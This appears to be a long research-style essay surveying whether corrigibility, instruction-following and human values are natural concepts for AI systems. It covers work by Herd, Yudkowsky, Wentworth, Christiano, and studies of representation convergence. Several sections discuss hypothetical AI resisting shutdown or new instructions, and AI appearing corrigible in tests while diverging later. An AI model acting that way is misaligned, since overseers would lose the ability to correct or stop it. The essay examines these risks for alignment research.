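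Listeners can agree perfectly and still miss what the founder meant. If they all assume that success means profit, their notes will match, but the founder may have meant keeping the workshop in the village for another generation. The notes then reflect the conventional reading of the sentence. The founder's intent doesn't explain why the notes agree, so mediation fails for intent. In the door example, the conventional and intended readings are the same.

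Listeners who had worked with the founder for years would do much better, because they had learned what the founder cares about. The main objection to Herd's argument starts from this point.

### Do instructions presuppose values?

Yudkowsky gave the classic version of this objection in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. You ask for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You also care about burns, trauma, and whether the family dog dies fetching help, and you can't foresee which of these concerns the device's next plan will violate. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

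Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that a language model's ability to interpret "get my mother out" correctly doesn't address the essay's argument. His argument is about how complicated a system's goal would have to be, and he doesn't claim that a superintelligence couldn't understand human values.

The post *intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) applies the objection to instructions. Any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the system must either use its own judgment or ask. The answer will be ambiguous too, so at some point the system has to stop asking and act. It also has to settle conflicts between instructions, such as making code fast and making it easy to maintain. And it must refuse requests whose results would horrify the person who made them. The post argues that a system that did all this well would in effect be acting on its principals' idealised values, while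 one that did it less well would eventually diverge from what they want. *The limits of corrigibility* similarly argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as an AI system's decisions become more powerful and longer-term.

There are many stages between these extremes. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes how different systems might respond when asked to cure a patient's cancer. A system with no grasp of human intentions might propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and its users would have to veto it. A system that knows people care about health would plan to seal the blood vessels it cut. A more sophisticated one would predict what its users want from a model of their psychology, and a still more sophisticated one would notice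 when some further fact might change their minds. At the top of the hierarchy, the system does what its users would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as it is.

Herd agreed with a commenter that there is a continuum from naive instruction-following to complete alignment with the principal's values. If so, this is a problem for the view that instruction-following is a single natural concept, because there may be no gap between neighbouring concepts to keep a system at the point where its developers want it.

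The objection shows that an instruction-follower needs to know a good deal about its principal's values, but not that it must adopt them as its own goals. An interpreter at a divorce negotiation has to understand what each spouse cares about to translate well, but can do so without taking a side. How much a system needs to know depends on the task, from very little in the door example to an enormous amount in the company example.

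In the comments on a follow-up post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd replies that getting instructions exactly right would indeed require a perfect understanding of the principal's values, but that clarification makes errors survivable. The principal can explain as much as they like, and the system can ask as much as it needs to. Herd also agrees with *intent alignment seems incoherent* that long-term intent is a mostly incoherent target, since people don't have many long-term intentions. Herd's claim covers only what a person means in the short term. In practice, the principal would replace "make my company succeed" with a long series of smaller requests whose meaning is clearer. This keeps the concept simple, but the principal has to spend more time on larger tasks.

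Clarification only works if the system notices that it might be wrong. Suppose it would misunderstand 10% of instructions, in line with Herd's estimate, but asks about nine in ten of those. It then misreads 1% without realising. The chance that it gets through 100 instructions with no such mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This is tolerable if the principal can undo the mistakes, but not if one of them is a signed contract or a deleted archive. Arbital also warns that users may stop checking a system that is almost always right.

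### Helpfulness is closer to human values

Herd's proposal leaves helpfulness out of the system's central goal "because we don't want to leave 'helpful' up to its interpretation". The principal may still instruct the system to be helpful in carefully defined ways.

Helpfulness includes aims that the person hasn't stated, such as the boss's wish for a holiday. A commenter on Herd's 2025 post imagines a system with as much initiative as possible that responds to "fetch me coffee" by reorganising the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want coffee. The person might well be better off, but to decide whether that would be helpful, the system has to weigh their values, including their health against their habits and their wish to be left alone.

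The listeners' notes show the same thing. Suppose the speaker says "close the door" and each listener writes down what would most help the speaker. One might write "close the door", another "fix the heating" and another "bring a jumper". Because these answers differ, helpfulness fails the redundancy test, though the request still passes. As a compromise, the system could mention an unstated aim and let the user decide. Arbital recommends this when a system predicts that further knowledge would change the user's mind, unless its model of the user is very trustworthy.

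The principal's intent also doesn't cover harm to other people, except where the principal cares about it. Developers currently handle this by training models to refuse harmful requests. Another commenter on Herd's 2025 post argues that refusals and lists of forbidden actions won't be enough as AI systems become more capable, because there will be too many ways for a request to hurt somebody. The system would have to predict and weigh the consequences for others, so it would need to apply human values.

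### Does corrigibility have a simple core?

A system that reliably followed instructions would stop when told to, which is part of corrigibility. Some researchers think corrigibility is a simple concept. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a possible core, in which the system sees itself as its programmers see it, as an incomplete and possibly flawed system that they are trying to correct from outside. If it calculated that some drastic action would be wonderful, it would recognize that the calculation might be wrong and consult the programmers.

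This description includes none of the details of human values, so Arbital suggests that the core might be the same if aliens were building an AI, or if an AI were building another AI. This is a bolder claim about naturalness than Herd's, but it is about what builders would want, which they might not be able to achieve. Yudkowsky, for example, accepts that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values but doubts that training could instil it. Arbital also warns that testing a trained version would be hard, since a system might seem corrigible at first and interpret the principle very differently once it was more intelligent.

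Some evidence suggests that corrigibility can be specified separately from values. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method for turning nearly any goal, without a loss of performance, into a version that accepts changes made through designated channels. This isn't evidence that learners would arrive at such a goal themselves.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggests where a natural concept of corrigibility might come from. Suppose your terminal goal, the only thing you care about for its own sake, is to bake one chocolate cake. You wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if you go out for cocoa powder, that errand is an instrumental goal, which you pursue only for the sake of the cake, so you would mind if the oven melted or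 you broke the eggs on your way out. Instrumental goals come with implicit constraints against spoiling the rest of the plan.

Now suppose your terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success and a customer orders the cake. You don't know what tomorrow's customers will want, so you avoid wasting anything that might be useful. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so you put the eggs back where they can find them and leave the counter clean. Wentworth and Lorell observe that this behavior looks a lot like corrigibility because it is predictable, easy for others to understand and unlikely to get in their way. They propose building a system whose top-level goals are all instrumental goals like these, with no terminal goal above them. The properties people want from corrigibility would then come from "a single coherent underlying concept", and so might extend to situations nobody had thought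 of.

The proposal resembles the redundancy condition in that Wentworth and Lorell hope roughly the same constraints appear in many plans for many different goals, so that a learner could pick them up from almost any of them. A sceptical commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and saw no reason for such a system to respect agents who want something else. The reply was that the constraints apply whatever other agents want, because they protect resources needed for nearly every goal. The commenter found this helpful but still doubted that such hard constraints would show up in practice. Wentworth and Lorell have not yet made the idea mathematically precise.

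Even if they are right, a considerate chef isn't necessarily obedient. The constraints require the chef to stay out of everybody's way but don't specify whose orders to follow, so instruction-following needs at least one more element, a particular principal.

### The basin of attraction

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a system doesn't need to be perfectly corrigible at first. A corrigible system with only a rough model of its principal's preferences can still predict that the principal would want the model improved, so it helps improve it. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong copy of the principal's values has a reason to resist correction, because any correction would make things worse according to the values it has. Christiano described a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, in which systems that start close enough tend to become more corrigible.

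This argument could hold even if corrigibility weren't a natural abstraction, because a basin of attraction would give developers more room for error. It is also unclear whether corrigibility is special in having such a basin. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether human values might have one too.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that the process would stall. If you had to build a cargo ship that could survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but could only test it on a lake, you would soon find and fix the leaks. Most of the work would be predicting how the ocean differs from the lake, and more lake tests wouldn't help much with that. Similarly, developers can train away the bad behavior they observe, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the system to pass their tests. The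 system might be no better than they are at predicting how it will change once it has learned more and redesigned parts of itself.

In one of the post's examples, a person behaves well because they imagine what a mentor would say. If they know the mentor well enough, they can avoid whatever the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would reject on reflection. An instruction-follower that models its principal in detail could go wrong in the same way.

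Herd agreed in a comment on this post that "there really isn't much of a basin". Herd still expected a roughly human-level system to be of real help if it was, or believed it was, on its developers' side, but thought it could turn against them as soon as it discovered its goals differed from theirs.

### Herd's 2025 update

By then Herd had become less optimistic. In the 2025 post, Herd still thinks instruction-following is probably easier than full value alignment and more likely to be what developers try, but harder than the 2024 argument suggested.

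One reason for the lower estimate is that "follow instructions" can mean several things. Developers train models to carry out the last instruction they received. A capable system with that goal has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down or giving it a new instruction, since either would stop it from finishing the current job. Herd's best fix is to make following the next instruction the system's top priority. But that gives the system a reason to refuse to shut down, because it can't follow instructions when it is off. So Herd adds a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the last one. Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, though language models are already fairly good at balancing several priorities.

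A system with any of these goals would summarise a document in the same way, but its behaviour would depend on which goal it had when someone tried to shut it down. "Do what the principal means" sounds like one concept, and anyone who grasped it would understand that the principal also means to be able to stop the system. However, training on completed tasks could just as well produce one of the other goals.

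Another reason is that developers don't train for instruction-following alone. Herd lists four objectives in current practice: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A system with memory could think about how these objectives fit together and act on its conclusions, which Herd finds hard to predict. If instruction-following were the only objective, Herd thinks the system would be more likely to settle on it.

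The higher estimate of likelihood has little to do with naturalness. It rests on incentives that companies would have whether or not the concept was easy to learn. Developers probably wouldn't release a model that often ignored its users, and the people who build a powerful system will want to control it. A commenter on Herd's 2024 post adds that customers pay for AI that serves their own purposes, not humanity's.

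Herd thinks Max Harms's proposal to make corrigibility a system's only target would probably work better, if researchers could choose. It would avoid the conflict over shutdown and the mixture of goals. It would also test more directly whether corrigibility is a simple concept that a model can learn. But Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs.

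## The case that neither concept is natural for a nonhuman mind

The two cases so far assume that an AI system will have some counterpart to concepts such as "fair" or "what she meant". Yudkowsky doubts it. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he described an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He made a more graded claim in a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He expects an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well where they serve only to predict the natural world, less well where they concern action, and worst where they are reflective. A concept is reflective if its boundary depends on the thinker's own internal workings. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

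### From electrons to effort

Any mind that has to predict chemistry will do better with the concept of an electron, no matter how that mind is built. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.

Concepts about action depend more on the actor. Only a creature with hands and legs would treat a doorknob as something to turn and a kerb as something to step over. A system that acts by sending commands to other software has different opportunities for action, or affordances, and would probably group things by those.

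Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether a book is easy to understand depends on the reader's memory, knowledge and willingness to make an effort, though people talk as if easiness were a property of the book. An AI with nothing like effort may not have this concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them. Yudkowsky adds that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

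A small calculation illustrates how two such notions can come apart. Suppose each text has either short or long sentences, common or rare words, and consistent or inconsistent terminology, with all eight combinations equally likely. A person finds a text easy if its sentences are short and its words common. A machine that can hold a sentence of any length in memory finds a text easy if its words are common and its terminology consistent. They give the same verdict on three quarters of the texts, which sounds like decent agreement, but most of those are texts that both find hard. When the machine finds a text easy, the person does so half the time, and otherwise one time in six. Knowing the machine's verdict therefore reduces the uncertainty about the person's from 0.81 bits only to

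¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.65 ≈ 0.74 bits

Neither of them is wrong about the texts.

Human values might be reflective in this sense because much of what people care about for its own sake is their own experience, such as being happy or free from pain. Most people also want some control over their own future. One commenter on Wentworth's post contrasted this with a robot whose only goal is to minimise the amount of blue in the universe, a goal that involves the robot only to the extent that the robot is blue.

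Corrigibility, as Arbital describes it, requires a system to reason about its own possible flaws. Instruction-following also requires some reflection, because the system must notice when an instruction is unclear and check what it means. But an instruction may seem perfectly clear to a system that is about to misread it.

The boundary between reflective and ordinary concepts is blurry. One commenter gave "marriage" as an example of a concept that is not reflective. Another objected that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had. People's brains also differ, so by Yudkowsky's argument people should misunderstand each other to some extent. Commenters who discussed this agreed that it was a matter of degree, but nobody said how much difference would be too much.

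Language models only partly fit the gradient. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared models' grasp of concepts with people's and found that language alone was enough for domains such as emotion and mental visualisation. The models did much worse on sensorimotor knowledge, meaning how things feel to the senses and how the body acts on them. Yudkowsky would predict their weakness on action but not their strength on emotion, since emotions depend on the thinker's internals as much as anything does. The models probably do better on emotion because people write about their feelings at length but rarely describe how to grip a cup.

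*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a gap in abstract concepts as well. It repeated two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, this time with 21 language models. Humans and models showed a large and consistent difference in how much abstract concepts drew on bodily and emotional experience. However, two models had internal features related to these kinds of experience, so a model can evidently represent them without relying on them as people do.

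### If translation failed completely

Wentworth's post describes what would follow if natural abstraction failed altogether. Suppose a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's internal language would be too long to fit in the system. Developers could not then give the system human values, because it could not represent them. They also could not achieve Herd's more modest target of making it follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the words meant. Following "close the door" requires far less than following "give people what they value", but it still requires a concept of a door and of what would satisfy the speaker.

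Other safeguards would fail for the same reason. A system that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own idea of "human", and might replace us with something that needs fewer resources and that we wouldn't recognise as human. Researchers who tried to read its thoughts would find only rough correlations with human concepts. Wentworth allows one exception. Corrigibility might be so natural that it translates even into a very alien mind, which is also one of Yudkowsky's hopes.

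This scenario is deliberately extreme. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the system. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. If there are 2ⁿ equally likely translations, developers relying on such labels need at least n of them to identify the right one, and far more if the system could already predict most of the labels.

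Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this, and thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable if Yudkowsky is right.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about instructions. They accept that developers would not have to list every human preference if they built a system to "do what we mean". But the system would still need the right notion of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect both notions to involve many value-laden concepts.

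One objection to the extreme scenario is that a system unable to translate any human concept couldn't read our science books either. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, which would give people a long time to unplug it. This objection works well against a complete failure of translation, but not against Yudkowsky's gradient. A system could learn all about electrons from our textbooks and still have a poor counterpart of our concept "fair".

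Conitzer argues in a book chapter that a superintelligent system would be hard to instruct even if it were willing to obey. It would probably have options that no human has thought of, and our concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. Conitzer admits that direct examples are impossible, since a human would have to think of them. The difficulty lies in what people can ask for, so it would remain even if the system understood every human concept perfectly.

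### The quantum-field machine

Many readers found the scenario puzzling, because an AI that can talk to people must surely understand their concepts. Wentworth answered with a toy model in which the AI predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. Humans and their ideas are in the simulation somewhere, but the AI never uses those ideas in its own thinking. To pass an exam, it doesn't need to understand the questions. It can simulate the physical system that is the grader and produce whichever marks on the paper lead to a good grade. (Wentworth was playing devil's advocate, and doesn't expect a real AI to work like this.)

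Suppose someone asks this machine to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. One commenter suggested that the machine could settle any doubt about what "company" or "accept" means by predicting what a human would say. Another replied that this works only while there is an actual human to predict. If a philosopher's judgements guided the machine's training, it might have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the contents of one computer's memory. Both would match the philosopher's opinions until the philosopher left or someone reused the memory. After that, the machine's predictions would have nothing to do with moral philosophy.

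The first commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that a machine trained on huge amounts of English would get constant practice in turning its simulations into English, so it should develop a good translation. The commenter added that the machine could also simulate the philosopher and ask.

The disagreement depends on what training rewards. If many internal procedures fit every training example, which one a learner acquires depends on which is simplest for it. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that the simplest procedure will usually involve the philosopher's opinions and not the air in the room. A real network also has too little capacity to simulate quantum fields, which makes it much more likely to learn short summaries of people. The toy model shows that predicting humans well doesn't logically require human concepts, but it gives little reason to expect a real learner to do without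 them.

### How humans became kind

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) makes a different argument for pessimism. It argues against the hope that an AI trained among people, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to care about them much as humans came to care about one another. This hope has some support from the human case, since people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, which makes real caring useful, and sociopaths have not taken over the population.

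Soares replies that kindness was useful to our ancestors, probably because it helped them form alliances, and that other traits could have been just as useful. Potential allies might trust a creature because it has a long record of honesty, or because they can see how it thinks. Even creatures that do adopt some of their allies' aims can differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they punish. A mind that differed from ours in these details might do things we wouldn't call nice.

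Human empathy may depend on an accident of how human minds are built. Soares finds it plausible that people model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone's pain can be painful. An AI might have no single thing that corresponds to pain, and might model humans in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself. In that case, the same training would not produce empathy.

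Finally, a system might lose its kindness when it thinks about its own goals. A system that was nice only to people in front of its camera might notice the inconsistency. It could then extend its kindness to people it can't see, as we would hope, or drop kindness altogether.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to other human drives in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. Any capable mind has to seek out information, and people do so partly because they enjoy it. Another mind could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigate when the expected benefit justifies the effort. If it noticed that odd patches of ground sometimes conceal something valuable, it could make a policy of checking them whenever doing so takes little effort. They concede that language models may come to value some such strategies for their own sake, as humans do, but see no reason why the result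 should resemble human curiosity.

These arguments are about what a mind wants, not which concepts it has. Every capable learner might have a precise concept of kindness without being kind. Soares gives good reasons not to expect kindness as a by-product of intelligence or of social training, but they don't show that the concept of kindness is unnatural.

They also leave open what happens when a model starts with human concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another part of the supplement. They accept that training on text makes concepts such as love and friendship more salient to an AI, but write that this "doesn't help much". They still expect its drives to come from a complicated tangle of internal forces, in which those concepts may play a part without having their human meanings.

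Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, gives the human data more weight in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Current models must learn very early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. Carlsmith argues that this makes such concepts more likely to structure the models' motivations, though a model can understand the concepts without caring about them. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genes, so evolution couldn't directly give them the goal of spreading their genes. Carlsmith's argument is a fair reply to Soares's comparison with human evolution, though he doesn't claim that it settles the matter.

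### Does predicting people require their concepts?

A commenter on Wentworth's post granted that human values depend on human internals, but pointed out that so does everything people do. An efficient model of a world full of people should therefore contain their values as fairly explicit variables, even if the system never applies them to itself. With less confidence, the commenter expected such a model to include what people would come to value after more thought. When someone tries and fails to explain what they would want if they were wiser, knowing what they mean makes them easier to predict, just as knowing the correct answer makes students' mistakes easier to predict.

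Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tested something close to Yudkowsky's own example in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. They trained linear probes on 60 language models to find out whether the models' internal activity reflects how hard people find a problem. For competition mathematics, the probes' predictions had a correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty ratings, and the correlation rose with model size. Probes were much less accurate at predicting how difficult problems were for language models, as measured by the models' performance.

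This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if models had only a machine's notion of difficulty. The models also seem to use the human notion. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a model's activity towards "easier", it made fewer things up and solved more problems. However, a probe may pick up features that merely accompany difficulty, such as the topic. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is also only part of what "easy to understand" means.

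Models do worse when asked about difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about which questions are hard, but that their consensus differed systematically from students' experience. The models' own knowledge kept them from imitating struggling students, and they were poor at recognizing their own limits. The study didn't give them examples of real students' errors, which might have helped. A probe can extract information that a model fails to use in its answers, so the two findings are compatible, but an AI tutor would help students only through its answers.

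The reply from prediction is fairly strong evidence that a model will represent human concepts. If many kinds of predictor need these concepts, the reply also supports the view that different models share them. It doesn't show that a model will act on them. The commenter who made the reply agreed, and saw little reason for these representations to be related to the AI's own values in a way we would like. Another commenter compared the AI to an actor, who can play a serial killer convincingly without feeling the urge to kill.

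A powerful system might understand human concepts and still prefer others. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but expects powerful AIs to understand humans perfectly well. The human picture of the world contains errors, and a system that aims for far fewer may need a very different picture. It could still study the human one, much as a historian can explain the belief that the planets circled the Earth without sharing it. Human concepts would then be natural for predicting humans, but the system would plan with different ones.

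Wentworth made a similar argument in a reply to Yudkowsky about a year and a half after the original exchange. "Easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, but Wentworth doesn't expect an AI to use it as a person does. Developers could still use such a concept, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it on its own. Wentworth also doubts that developers would need many reflective concepts at first, since the tasks Wentworth most wants from a strong AI are in science and engineering.

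### Values described from outside

Another reply is that a biologist can describe what an animal values without sharing those values. One commenter expected to be able to learn what an intelligent alien species finds easy, what it values and what it considers ethical without relying on introspection. On this view, a reflective concept becomes an ordinary one once we specify whose it is. Whether a text is easy to understand depends on the reader, so once we name Maria as the reader, the question is about a fact we can learn by studying her. In the example of the texts, the machine could learn that she has trouble with long sentences and predict her verdict every time, even though it has no such trouble itself.

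This removes any barrier in principle, but an outside description can be hard to learn. People can take a shortcut by asking what they would think in the other person's place. A system built very differently has to learn from data what people get from this shortcut, and it may have little data about the unusual situations where mistakes matter most.

There may also be more than one correct description of what humans value. A commenter gave the example of a thermostat. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but it would behave the same way if it only wanted its own sensor to be at 20 degrees, and nothing determines whether it would want to be repaired if it broke. The commenter suggested that human values would be similarly ambiguous to a superintelligence.

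A defender of the outside view answered that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that rule out some situations, and that evidence about evolution and the brain can narrow down what those goals are. The proponent of the thermostat example replied that any particular person's goal is still hard to identify. Someone who drives to work may want above all to survive but misjudge the risk, or may judge the risk correctly and care about other things too.

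An outside description is therefore most convincing for stated and revealed values, which a system can check against what people say and do. It is much less convincing for idealised values, because different descriptions may fit all the evidence. Even a perfect description wouldn't give the system a reason to act on it.

### Is corrigibility reflective after all?

In the same late reply, Wentworth suggested that corrigibility may not be a reflective concept. Arbital's route to it is reflective, since an AI has to imagine building another AI while prone to error, work out how it would want that AI to behave, and then behave that way itself. But the resulting behaviour might be quite simple to describe directly. Similarly, "the dish my grandmother would cook if she were in my kitchen" is a complicated description involving two people's minds, but the dish may be an omelette, which can be described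 without mentioning either person.

Wentworth thinks *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* may offer a more direct description. The considerate chef it describes follows constraints that are mostly about the state of the kitchen.

The reply successfully separates a concept from one way of defining it, but it is less clear whether it works for all of corrigibility. "Don't use up what others need" is mostly about the environment, but a corrigible system must also let its principal correct it and must not manipulate the principal. The line between informing people and manipulating them still depends on how human minds work and what people would object to. Wentworth also acknowledges that corrigibility may have no simple core. If it does have one, more kinds of mind could represent it, but they would still need a reason to act on it.

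### A separate worry about pointing

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI at what its developers intend, or in any other direction they choose, even if what they intend has a reasonably short translation into the AI's concepts during training. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this than about alien concepts.

Wentworth replied that the two of them probably don't disagree about this, because Wentworth doesn't expect today's style of training to do it either. Wentworth hopes for other techniques, such as redirecting a system's search for solutions toward a chosen concept. That works only if the concept exists inside the system in a form researchers can find, so Wentworth's approach depends even more on natural abstraction than ordinary training does.

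## Whether different models converge on the same concepts

If natural abstractions exist, separately trained models should learn many of the same concepts. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same inputs and comparing their internal activity. Most of these comparisons use photographs and captions, but some cover moral concepts and preferences.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

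*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training data and purpose. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner would infer the reality that produces them.

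A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. Two models have different axes, so there is no use in comparing coordinates directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input they listed the k nearest other inputs according to model A, made the same list for model B, and counted how many appeared in both:

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours on both lists) / k

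Suppose one model places a photo of a ferry nearest to a tugboat, a yacht and a bridge, and another places it nearest to the tugboat, the yacht and a bus. They share two of three neighbors, so the overlap for the ferry is two thirds. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbors compared (three here) and n is the number of inputs.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar neighbour lists, while the lists of weaker models varied more. To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues gave the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbour lists matched those of the vision models.

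The highest of these scores was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The two lists of ten neighbours, drawn from 1,024 image–caption pairs, shared 1.6 entries on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, larger networks are better at finding the best of those that remain, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. However, the paper's mathematical argument assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", to use the paper's own example. The paper also found that the overlap between vision and language models' representations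 rose with more detailed captions, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it fell with shorter ones. Pictures and captions usually leave out people's values.

### How much of the similarity is chance?

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, researchers make a table of how similarly it represents each pair of inputs, and CKA measures how closely the two models' tables match. It therefore depends on the global arrangement of the representations, including how far apart distant ones are.

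*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can get higher CKA scores by chance. A wider model describes each input with more numbers, which raises the CKA score even between unrelated models. A deeper model has more layers, the successive steps of its computation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more layers to compare.

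To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole analysis many times. The score that only about 5% of the results exceeded became the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models, counting scores below the threshold as zero. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

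This is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two people can have the same concept of a dog without agreeing on exactly how much a dog differs from a boat.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may have removed the global trend. The threshold for a best match tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, and that chance score can grow faster with model size than the observed score does. For example, if the observed score rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.50 in a large one while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

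In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the observed score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at fixed depths instead of picking the best match, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families they tested. Global convergence is therefore an open question, especially since the LLaMA-1 result rests on only three model sizes.

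Their experiments also make the surviving trend in neighbour overlap look less secure. In the BLOOMZ family, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at a middle layer was 0.84 with extreme values clipped beforehand and −0.92 without clipping.

### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It covers the whole collection, and it uses distances as well as which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. It includes a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, this measure links all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models share.

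This measure also rose with model size after calibration, but it mostly repeats the old measure with k set to 1, so the rise does little to show convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. A shortest network always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly every pair of models, but had no established trend with size.

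The result about distances is clearer. In a test by You and colleagues, a shared neighbour earned less credit if the two models placed it at different distances. When a 10% mismatch removed about three fifths of the credit, the local score fell to 39% of its original value. Under a rule ten times as strict, it fell to about 6%. The score's rise with model size also flattened.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that models share a record of which attributes each thing has, but differ in how much weight they give each attribute. This would explain why two inputs with many attributes in common are neighbours in both models, even though the exact distances differ. As evidence, they broke models' activity down into a small number of active features per input and found that these features often matched across models better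 than the original activity did.

If the same is true of moral concepts, two models could both represent a white lie as dishonest and kind, but still weigh honesty and kindness differently.

### Coarse groups and fine distinctions

The original tests used only 1,024 image–caption pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used up to a million and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to match vision models more closely.

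Part of the reason is that neighbours get closer as a collection grows, so the same test measures agreement on finer distinctions. The ten nearest towns on a map of a hundred towns may be spread over a whole region, but on a map of ten thousand they are all close by. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. That is still about 14 times the chance level, but more than 99% of the entries on the two lists differ. If the number of neighbours grows along with the collection, overlap stays fairly steady, which suggests that the models share coarse groupings.

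Shi and colleagues also measured how quickly overlap fell for different kinds of pairs. The table applies their median rates to a 64-fold increase in the number of images, with the number of neighbours fixed at ten.

| Pair of models | Share of the overlap that remains |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models that differ in their random starting point | 96% |
| Two vision models | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
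| Unrelated models | 2% |

So models that have nearly everything in common also draw the same fine distinctions, and models with less in common agree on them less. The differences in the table could come from the kind of input, the design or the training data, so we can't tell from the table which of these is responsible.

Helpfulness depends heavily on fine distinctions. An answer that serves the user and one that only flatters them may have the same topic, tone and most of the same words. Almost any language model would represent both as very different from a train timetable. A developer needs to know whether models also separate the two answers from each other in the same way, and can learn little about that from agreement on coarse groups.

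### Similarity without shared learning

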